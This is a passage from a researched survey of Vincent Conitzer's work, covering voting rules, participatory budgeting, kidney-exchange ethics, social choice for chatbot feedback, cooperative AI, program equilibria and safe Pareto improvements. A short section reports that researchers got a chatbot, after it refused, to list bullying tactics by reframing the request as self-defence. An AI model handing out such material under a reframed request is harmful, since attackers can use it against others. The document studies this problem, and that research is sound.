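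Committee elections are a special case of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. Here the fair share is a share of the budget, and projects differ in cost. Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron's Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. When all projects cost the same, the rule satisfies extended justified representation. Its use in Wieliczka, Poland, and Aarau, Switzerland, in 2023 is the clearest practical use of the idea, though the rule did not come from Conitzer's group.

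Freeman and Peters studied a version in which each voter proposes a complete division of the money. Taking the median proposal for each project discourages exaggeration, but the medians may not add up to the budget. If three voters each want to give everything to a different project, all three medians are zero. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2021), written with David Pennock and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, solves this by adding artificial votes and shifting them until the medians add up, while keeping honest voting each voter's best strategy.

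Researchers have also applied justified representation to deliberation with AI. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues had a language model draft statements from people's written opinions and predict how strongly each person would endorse them. An algorithm then picked a short list of statements under a variant of the condition, so that any large group with a shared view would be represented. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe this approach as one of several ways AI can help groups reach shared positions.

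### Learning from data that someone has picked

Statistical methods usually assume the data are a fair sample, but a job applicant who sends in a few papers out of fifty has chosen the best ones. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer studied such cases in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected* (2019). In their model, a decision-maker sets a policy knowing that the person supplying the samples wants a particular decision.

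The number of samples the decision-maker asks for can matter a great deal. Suppose each paper by a strong researcher has a 20 percent chance of being outstanding, each paper by a weak researcher has a 5 percent chance, and both have written fifty papers. A committee that asks for one outstanding paper learns little, because the strong applicant almost certainly has one and the weak applicant has one 92 percent of the time. If it asks for six, the strong applicant can supply them about 95 percent of the time and the weak applicant about 4 percent of the time.

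In a second paper that year, *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*, they let the supplier alter samples as well and looked for the exact conditions under which a decision-maker can still tell good suppliers from bad. This depends on whether the bad supplier can imitate the good one. In the simplest case, a good supplier reports samples as they are. Let g(S) be the probability that such a sample falls in a set S, and let b(S′) be the probability that a bad supplier draws something that can be passed off as a member of S. If g(S) is greater than b(S′) for some S, the decision-maker can separate the two by counting how many reports fall in S, given enough samples. If no such set exists, the bad supplier can reproduce the good one's reports exactly, so more data will not help.

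For example, suppose good students score high on 60 percent of tests and bad students on 40 percent. If students can hide a score but not forge one, the 20-point gap remains, and enough tests will reveal it. If they can turn any score into a high one, the tests can't distinguish good students from bad. Krishnaswamy, Zhang and colleagues extended this work to practical classifiers in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2021). The paper considers applicants for credit or college admission who may leave out unfavorable information.

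Peer review can be manipulated in a similar way. Large conferences assign papers by computer, using a score for how well each reviewer fits each paper. Reviewers influence these scores by stating which papers they want, so a dishonest reviewer can try to get a friend's paper and praise it, or a rival's and recommend rejecting it. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020), by Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues including Conitzer, limits a dishonest reviewer's chances by capping the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper, for example at one half. A linear program finds the probabilities that give the best expected fit under the cap. The method then draws an assignment with those probabilities, using the same kind of decomposition that Korzhyk had used for guards and targets.

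On data from past conferences, a cap of one half kept more than 90 percent of the best possible fit. The method is weaker against groups, because if three colluders all reach the cap for a paper, an average of 1.5 of them are still assigned to it. Jecmen and colleagues showed that controlling the chance of particular pairs reviewing the same paper is NP-hard in general, though easy in a useful special case. Conferences adopted the idea, including AAAI, one of the largest in artificial intelligence, which randomized its assignments in 2022. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used that randomness to estimate how other assignment policies would have affected the reviews.

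Deng's dissertation, *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments* (2020), is about sellers who deal with the same buyers repeatedly, as websites do when they auction advertising space. These sellers can earn more by linking the sales. In the earlier example, a buyer values an item at 2 or 5 with equal probability, and the best single sale earns 2.5 on average. If the seller offers tomorrow's item today for 3.5, before the buyer knows its value, the buyer breaks even on average and the seller earns 3.5. But the buyer has to trust the seller to deliver, and loses 1.5 if the item turns out to be worth only 2 to them. Much of the theory is about how far a seller can link sales without asking buyers to accept such losses. Deng now works on advertising auctions in Google's Market Algorithms Group, increasingly on ones in which software bids for the advertisers. According to dblp, a computer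 science bibliography, Deng and Zhang were two of 26 co-authors on a 2024 survey of that field. Google evidently wanted Deng's expertise, but the job doesn't show that its auctions use any particular result from the dissertation.

### Asking the public who should get a kidney

Conitzer's work on ethics grew out of a collaboration at Duke with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, gave them a three-year grant of about $200,000 to study how to build ethics into AI. Several undergraduates joined, including Rachel Freedman, whose 2017 senior thesis became the project's most detailed experiment.

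In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. Software chooses the trades, usually to maximize the number of transplants, and often several solutions tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, broke these ties according to the public's moral judgments.

They first asked 100 people, recruited online, which patient features an allocation policy should and should not consider. Eighty people named age as relevant, 53 named health behavior such as drinking, and 44 named other health problems. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers used these features to create eight imaginary patients. A second group of 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs of patients and chose who should get the kidney in each.

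| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
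| 70, drinks heavily, past skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people choose patient i over patient j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j), where p_i and p_j are the two scores. For the first two patients in the table, this gives 1 / 1.236, or 81 percent. The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions with that many transplants, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score, so it never gives up a transplant to favor a preferred patient.

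In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62 percent of pairs. The standard algorithm treated all eight types alike, while the adapted one matched the top type almost twice as often as the bottom type. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order barely changed the results. This is reassuring, since a score four times as high doesn't mean that a life is four times as important.

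Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. Their participants were not a representative sample and received no medical advice, and each feature had only two values. Pooling everyone's answers into one ranking creates another problem, because if 81 percent prefer one patient to another, the other 19 percent have no effect on a tie between the two. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used the Duke data to try an alternative algorithm that draws its weights at random from an estimated spread of people's views, so that minority views sometimes prevail.

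Freedman went on to a doctorate at Berkeley and by 2024 belonged to its Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI safety. By then, combining conflicting moral judgments had become a practical problem for chatbot makers.

### Whose feedback should train a chatbot

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the company fits a reward model to predict which ones they prefer, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The usual reward model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as the kidney study. It treats disagreement as noise around one correct answer, even when people disagree because they hold different values.

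Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers are running an election without having chosen a voting rule. The twelve authors, who include the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Conitzer's student Emanuel Tewolde, drew on a workshop held in Berkeley in December 2023. They set out the questions that a developer has to answer:

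- What are people choosing between: single responses, mixtures of responses, or general principles?
- Who gives feedback, and how well do they represent the people the system affects?
- Do they compare, rank, rate or comment in their own words?
- How should the developer combine their answers, and which properties from voting theory matter here?
- Should anyone correct for biases in the answers, given that a "correction" could also remove inconvenient opinions?
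- Should there be one system for everyone or several for different groups?

They also proposed two ways to make the combining step explicit. In the first, a panel ranks each set of responses, a chosen voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. A variant trains a model of individual evaluators, then merges predicted ratings from a simulated population that mirrors the public. In the second, simulated evaluators vote on the responses themselves, and the chatbot either learns from the winners or returns the winner to the user. This approach could also elect several responses and show them side by side.

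The choice of voting rule matters when some responses are near-copies of others. Suppose six of ten evaluators prefer response X to response Y. When Y2, a slightly worse paraphrase of Y, is added, six people rank the responses X, Y, Y2, and four rank them Y, Y2, X. Under Borda, X gets 12 points and Y gets 14, so adding the paraphrase makes Y the winner. Language models often produce paraphrases, and Halpern and colleagues show that standard reward learning, if it has unlimited comparisons and can score each response freely, ranks responses exactly as Borda would.

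Strategic voting is a problem here too. If three evaluators honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, the average is 5. The first evaluator can lower it to 4, which is closer to their own view, by reporting 0 instead of 3. The median is 6 either way, so a developer who uses the median removes that incentive.

Researchers have since proved theorems about several of these concerns. Halpern and colleagues describe Procaccia and colleagues' remedy for near-copies, which gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, though someone still has to decide what counts as close. They also explain Ge and colleagues' discovery that a reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order from every evaluator. For example, if evaluators nearly always like longer answers, a model that scores answers only by length will learn to favor length. It will then get the order wrong when everyone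 prefers a clear 100-word answer to a muddled 110-word one. Real reward models use far more features, but they still have to use the same parameters for every comparison.

Other researchers drop the single score. One majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X, and no set of scores can express this. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two models, each rewarded when people prefer its response to the other's. If the three majorities are equally large, the equilibrium gives each response probability one third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Gölz and colleagues proved that this approach also has the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to lower-order terms, when comparisons reveal which response people prefer but not how strongly.

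The 2024 paper deserves only part of the credit for this work. Conitzer and colleagues cited Ge and colleagues' results and earlier work on the link with Borda, so others were already moving in the same direction. Some of the same people were also involved. Ariel Procaccia and Evi Micha, who both worked on the 2026 survey, had written with members of Conitzer's circle, Procaccia with Xia and Conitzer himself, and Micha with Brill. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) cited Conitzer and colleagues' paper within months and studied what a developer can conclude about a population's preferences from a small sample of people and issues.

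Some critics doubt that voting theory can show how to combine human feedback fairly. Abhilash Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues replied that the usual response is to relax the second condition, which leaves many workable rules. This is a good answer to the claim that fair aggregation is impossible, but developers must still choose among rules that can produce different winners.

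Halpern and colleagues, who favor the approach, identify two ways training a chatbot differs from an election. First, evaluators see only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and responses, so the system has to predict how they would have voted on the rest. Second, the outcome that matters is the chatbot's behavior, which can be poor even if the reward model combines opinions fairly, because heavy optimization makes the chatbot choose a slightly higher-scoring response almost every time. The explicit voting step that Conitzer and colleagues proposed does not by itself solve either problem.

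In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to starting from preferences, which they argue are a poor stand-in for values. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, negotiated and agreed on by the people concerned. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Conitzer and colleagues also allow people to vote on principles, and negotiators who cannot agree on a standard will still need some way to decide.

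## Cooperative AI and AI safety, 2018 to 2026

Around 2018 Conitzer's group began to study AI systems as players in games. Unlike a person, an AI system can be copied a thousand times or have its memory erased between decisions. A company can also publish the system's code, which lets other players see how it makes decisions, whereas classical game theory assumes that they can't. These features offer new approaches to cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems with different goals can reach outcomes that are good for all sides.

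The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

The usual remedy is to repeat the game, so that a player who defects today can expect others to defect tomorrow. Conitzer and Catherine Moon, whose 2018 dissertation was about promoting cooperation, had studied what happens when news of a defection spreads through a social network. They gave an algorithm for finding the largest group that can keep cooperating. In their experiments, gradual changes in the conditions could make that group shrink suddenly from everyone to nobody. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) concluded that repetition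 is a brittle solution. It also doesn't help with events that happen only once, such as a nuclear war.

In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Conitzer turned to the design of the agents themselves, including the choice of where one agent ends and another begins. He states in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer* that many of researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and beliefs start to fail as a result.

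### A laboratory and an agenda

FOCAL, the lab Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon, works on these questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) made its first major grant, of $500,000, to the lab, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research, now Polaris Ventures, gave another $3 million, according to CAIF's *Announcements*. Conitzer has advised CAIF, so its grant is weak evidence of outside approval. Caspar Oesterheld, who became Conitzer's student while Conitzer was at Duke, was the lab's assistant director and co-authored much of its work.

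The lab's 2023 agenda explains why giving each AI system nearly the right goals may not be enough. Suppose two systems jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each system's payoff is the overall quality, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But a system that drops to 6 gets 10, so 7 is not stable. The same incentive leads from 6 to 5, and so on down. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0, so users get the worst possible service from two systems whose goals are mostly about quality. With finer quality levels, the same thing happens even if the bonus is tiny.

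One remedy in the agenda comes from Yuan Deng's work with Conitzer on disarmament games. The players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before taking the next step. Deng and Conitzer proved that it is NP-hard in general to tell whether this can lead to a good outcome. But if players can also give up particular mixed strategies, they can always reach cooperation. People would find it hard to commit credibly to giving up a mixed strategy, but a programmer could write that commitment into an agent's code.

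### Programs that simulate each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. In the simplest cooperative equilibrium, both players submit the same program, which cooperates only if the other program is identical. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs of this type can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them down to. But these programs are fragile, because two slightly different versions will defect against each other.

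Other researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. Such programs can cooperate even when their code differs, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a simpler program. With a small probability, say 0.1, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

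When two copies meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of them cooperates without simulating, which has a 0.1 chance of happening at each step. Each program up the chain then copies that choice, so both players get 3. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average. An opponent cannot cooperate only when simulated, because it receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game. Randomizing does not help either, because an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1.4 + 2.5q − 0.9q² on average, which is highest at q = 1, where it equals 3.

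The probability has to be small, because at 0.6 a constant defector would get 3.4 and do better than a cooperator. But a smaller probability requires more computation. Two copies run a chain of 10 programs on average when the probability is 0.1, and 100 when it is 0.01, the value Conitzer and Oesterheld use in their agenda.

Oesterheld wrote the 2019 paper alone. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extended the work to larger groups. With three players, each program simulates the two others, and each simulated program does the same. If a program skips simulation with probability 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the process may never end. A program could simulate just one opponent at random, but if that opponent defected, the program could not tell whether the opponent had defected first or was punishing the third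 player.

Cooper and colleagues' solution lets all the programs read the same random numbers, which assign them a step in an imaginary repeated game. A program at step 5 simulates everyone at steps 1 to 4 and responds to what they did, while a program at step 1 acts without simulating anyone, so the process ends. They proved that these programs can support any achievable outcome that every player strictly prefers to the worst the others could force on them. Without shared random numbers, no programs that rely on simulation can match Tennenholtz's full result. They can still come close in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do.

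These theorems show that cooperation can be stable, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to end up in mutual defection in both repeated games and program games.

### Copies, predictions and trust

An AI system may also meet a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma without being able to read any code. Philosophers disagree about what it should do. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes. Its choice does not affect the copy's, so it defects. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it cooperates.

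*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may take one, and the seller has put $3 in every box he predicted she would leave. If his predictions are right 75 percent of the time, a causal decision theorist still buys, because at least one box must hold $3, and loses 25 cents on average. Oxford University Press included the paper in its "Best of Philosophy" for 2021, according to Conitzer's curriculum vitae.

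When players are copies of the same program, it can be easier to predict which equilibrium they will reach, because identical programs in identical positions behave alike. But in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025), Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium in which players in identical positions behave alike is in general as hard as finding any Nash equilibrium.

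Simulation can also replace trust. In the trust game, the first player can give the second $10, which triples on the way. The second can then return $15 or keep all $30. If they play once, the second has no reason to return anything, so the first gives nothing. This changes if the first player can pay $1 to simulate the second and see what it will do before deciding whether to give. In equilibrium, the first player simulates half the time and otherwise gives without checking, and the second returns the money 90 percent of the time. The first gains $3.50 on average and the second $15. Vojtěch Kovařík, a former FOCAL postdoc now at the Czech Technical University, studied such games with Oesterheld and Conitzer in 2023. They proved that simulation can help both players when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and that in some other games it leaves both worse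 off.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. People find it hard to agree on one when they cannot predict what would happen without it. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer considered principals who send delegates, such as AI agents, to bargain for them. In this setting, a safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played without the change.

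The idea builds on surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann described in 2017 and Oesterheld and Conitzer cite in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). A person who fears threats could make their agent care as much about losing a worthless token as about real harm. A threat against the token would then work as well as a threat of real harm, but carrying it out would hurt nobody.

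In one example of delegated bargaining, with payoffs from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), two companies have agents that can each insist or yield in a dispute. If both insist, the companies fight a ruinous lawsuit. The second company could also leave the market, which would give the first company a payoff of 8 and itself 0, but its agent would never choose this because yielding always gives the company a higher payoff. Before the agents bargain, the companies sign a binding agreement about what each result will lead to.

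| What the agents do | Default payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement | How the companies produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery, with 5 chances in 12 of the lawsuit and 7 in 12 of the default result when both yield |
| First insists, second yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second leaves the market, first pays it 3 |
| First yields, second insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second leaves the market, first pays it 5 |
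| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second leaves the market, first pays it 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The agents therefore face the same game on a different scale and have no reason to play differently. No outcome leaves either company worse off than before.

Making the lawsuit less damaging without changing anything else would not be safe. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each insists with probability 1/6, and each company gets 2.67 on average. If the lawsuit cost each side only 2, insisting would be less risky, so the agents would insist with probability 2/5 and the average would fall to 2.2. Under the agreement, the probability stays at 1/6 and the average rises to 3.83.

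The main objection is that the principals must still agree on which improvement to use. Another safe agreement would add 2 to the first company's payoff in every case and leave the second's unchanged, and a third would do the reverse. Each company would prefer the version that favors it, so they have to bargain over the agreement. If they fail, they play the original game and gain nothing. The guarantee also depends on the agents playing the two games alike. That assumption is reasonable for agents that respond only to payoffs, but a language model may play differently depending on how the game is described.

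Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between players make safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the agents play, a safe improvement exists in almost every game where the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, combines the idea with program games. If the default programs would produce a wasteful outcome, their programs "renegotiate" by switching to an outcome that is better for both sides.

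### Helping the right person

Conitzer also belongs to CoRe Safe AI (Conceptual Research on Safe AI), a newer center at Carnegie Mellon. Its members try to identify safety problems that current AI systems do not have but future ones may. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds the center.

Chatbots today often cannot tell why someone is asking a question. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they asked which tactics a coworker might use on them, so that they could prepare, it gave a list that a bully could use just as well. The fourteen authors, who include Conitzer, Sandholm, Tewolde and Kovařík, wanted to know whether a cleverer answer could always avoid this problem.

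They modeled the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker who gains exactly what she loses. The two cannot always compute their own best strategies, but the AI can. The theorem applies to nearly all such games and assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. Under these assumptions, three conditions cannot all hold:

- In every game, the AI's advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
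- In at least one game, the attacker cannot work out his best strategy from the advice.
- The AI gives the same advice to both, because it cannot tell who is asking.

The proof uses the fact that an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can easily find his own. In the earlier airport example, an unguarded terminal is worth 3 to the attacker and an unguarded garage 1. Suppose the defender loses whatever he gains. Her best plan divides the guard's time between the two places, so his best plan must make her indifferent between guarding one and guarding the other. If he attacks the terminal with probability q, she loses 3q on average by guarding the garage and 1 − q by guarding the terminal, so q must be 1/4. In a large game, the hard part is finding which actions each side should use. Once the attacker knows the defender's strategy, he can identify these actions and then only has to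 solve linear equations.

The result is limited in two ways. First, it counts anything that lets the attacker find his best strategy as harm, even if he does no more damage. A defender who follows her own best strategy is guaranteed a certain average payoff whatever the attacker does, so his knowledge hurts her only if she departs from that strategy. Second, the main version assumes that the players cannot solve games that an ordinary computer solves efficiently. Mattsson and colleagues address this with a security game in which finding the best strategy is as hard as the partition problem, the same problem that makes manipulation hard under the veto rule.

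They also studied players who lack information rather than computing power. Suppose a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure, and share it if both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she gets three quarters on average, but if it tells both, each gets half again. In other games, an AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by publishing some facts and withholding others. Sometimes the AI's presence hurts her. In one example, the attacker expects her to be well informed and changes his plan, which lowers her payoff from 3 to 2.

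The third condition seems easiest to relax. AI companies already restrict some of their most capable models to approved users at first. A chatbot could also ask a follow-up question that a real victim of bullying would find easy to answer, such as what the coworker had said so far. But attackers can learn to invent such details, so these questions work only if lying is difficult or the AI can check the answers.

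### Tests on language models and use by others

The coworker prompts illustrate the problem with a single model and do not measure how often it occurs. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues tested decision theory more systematically with *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which covers situations in which an agent faces a predictor or another agent that reasons as it does. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favor evidential decision theory on the questions that divide philosophers. This suggests that capable models might cooperate with their copies, though a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does when something is at stake.

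A smaller experiment bears on Conitzer's question of where one agent ends and another begins. Jiayuan Liu, who coauthored the impossibility theorem, programmed GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model to take turns adding a few words to an answer. Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* shows the result, a correct nine-step proof that neither model wrote alone.

Oesterheld now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, often in collaboration with Anthropic. He works on measuring and improving how models reason about questions without checkable answers. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* lists decision theory among the subjects of this work, so part of the FOCAL research has moved from proving theorems about idealized agents to training real ones.

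Most researchers who have extended the work on safe Pareto improvements have ties to Oesterheld or the lab. Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas, was a visiting scholar at FOCAL and has a fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation. DiGiovanni leads research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which also lists Oesterheld on its website. A wider group of researchers has worked on program equilibrium, but much of that work predates the lab. Tennenholtz's theorem is from 2004, and by 2014 researchers had published the first programs that cooperate on the basis of proofs.
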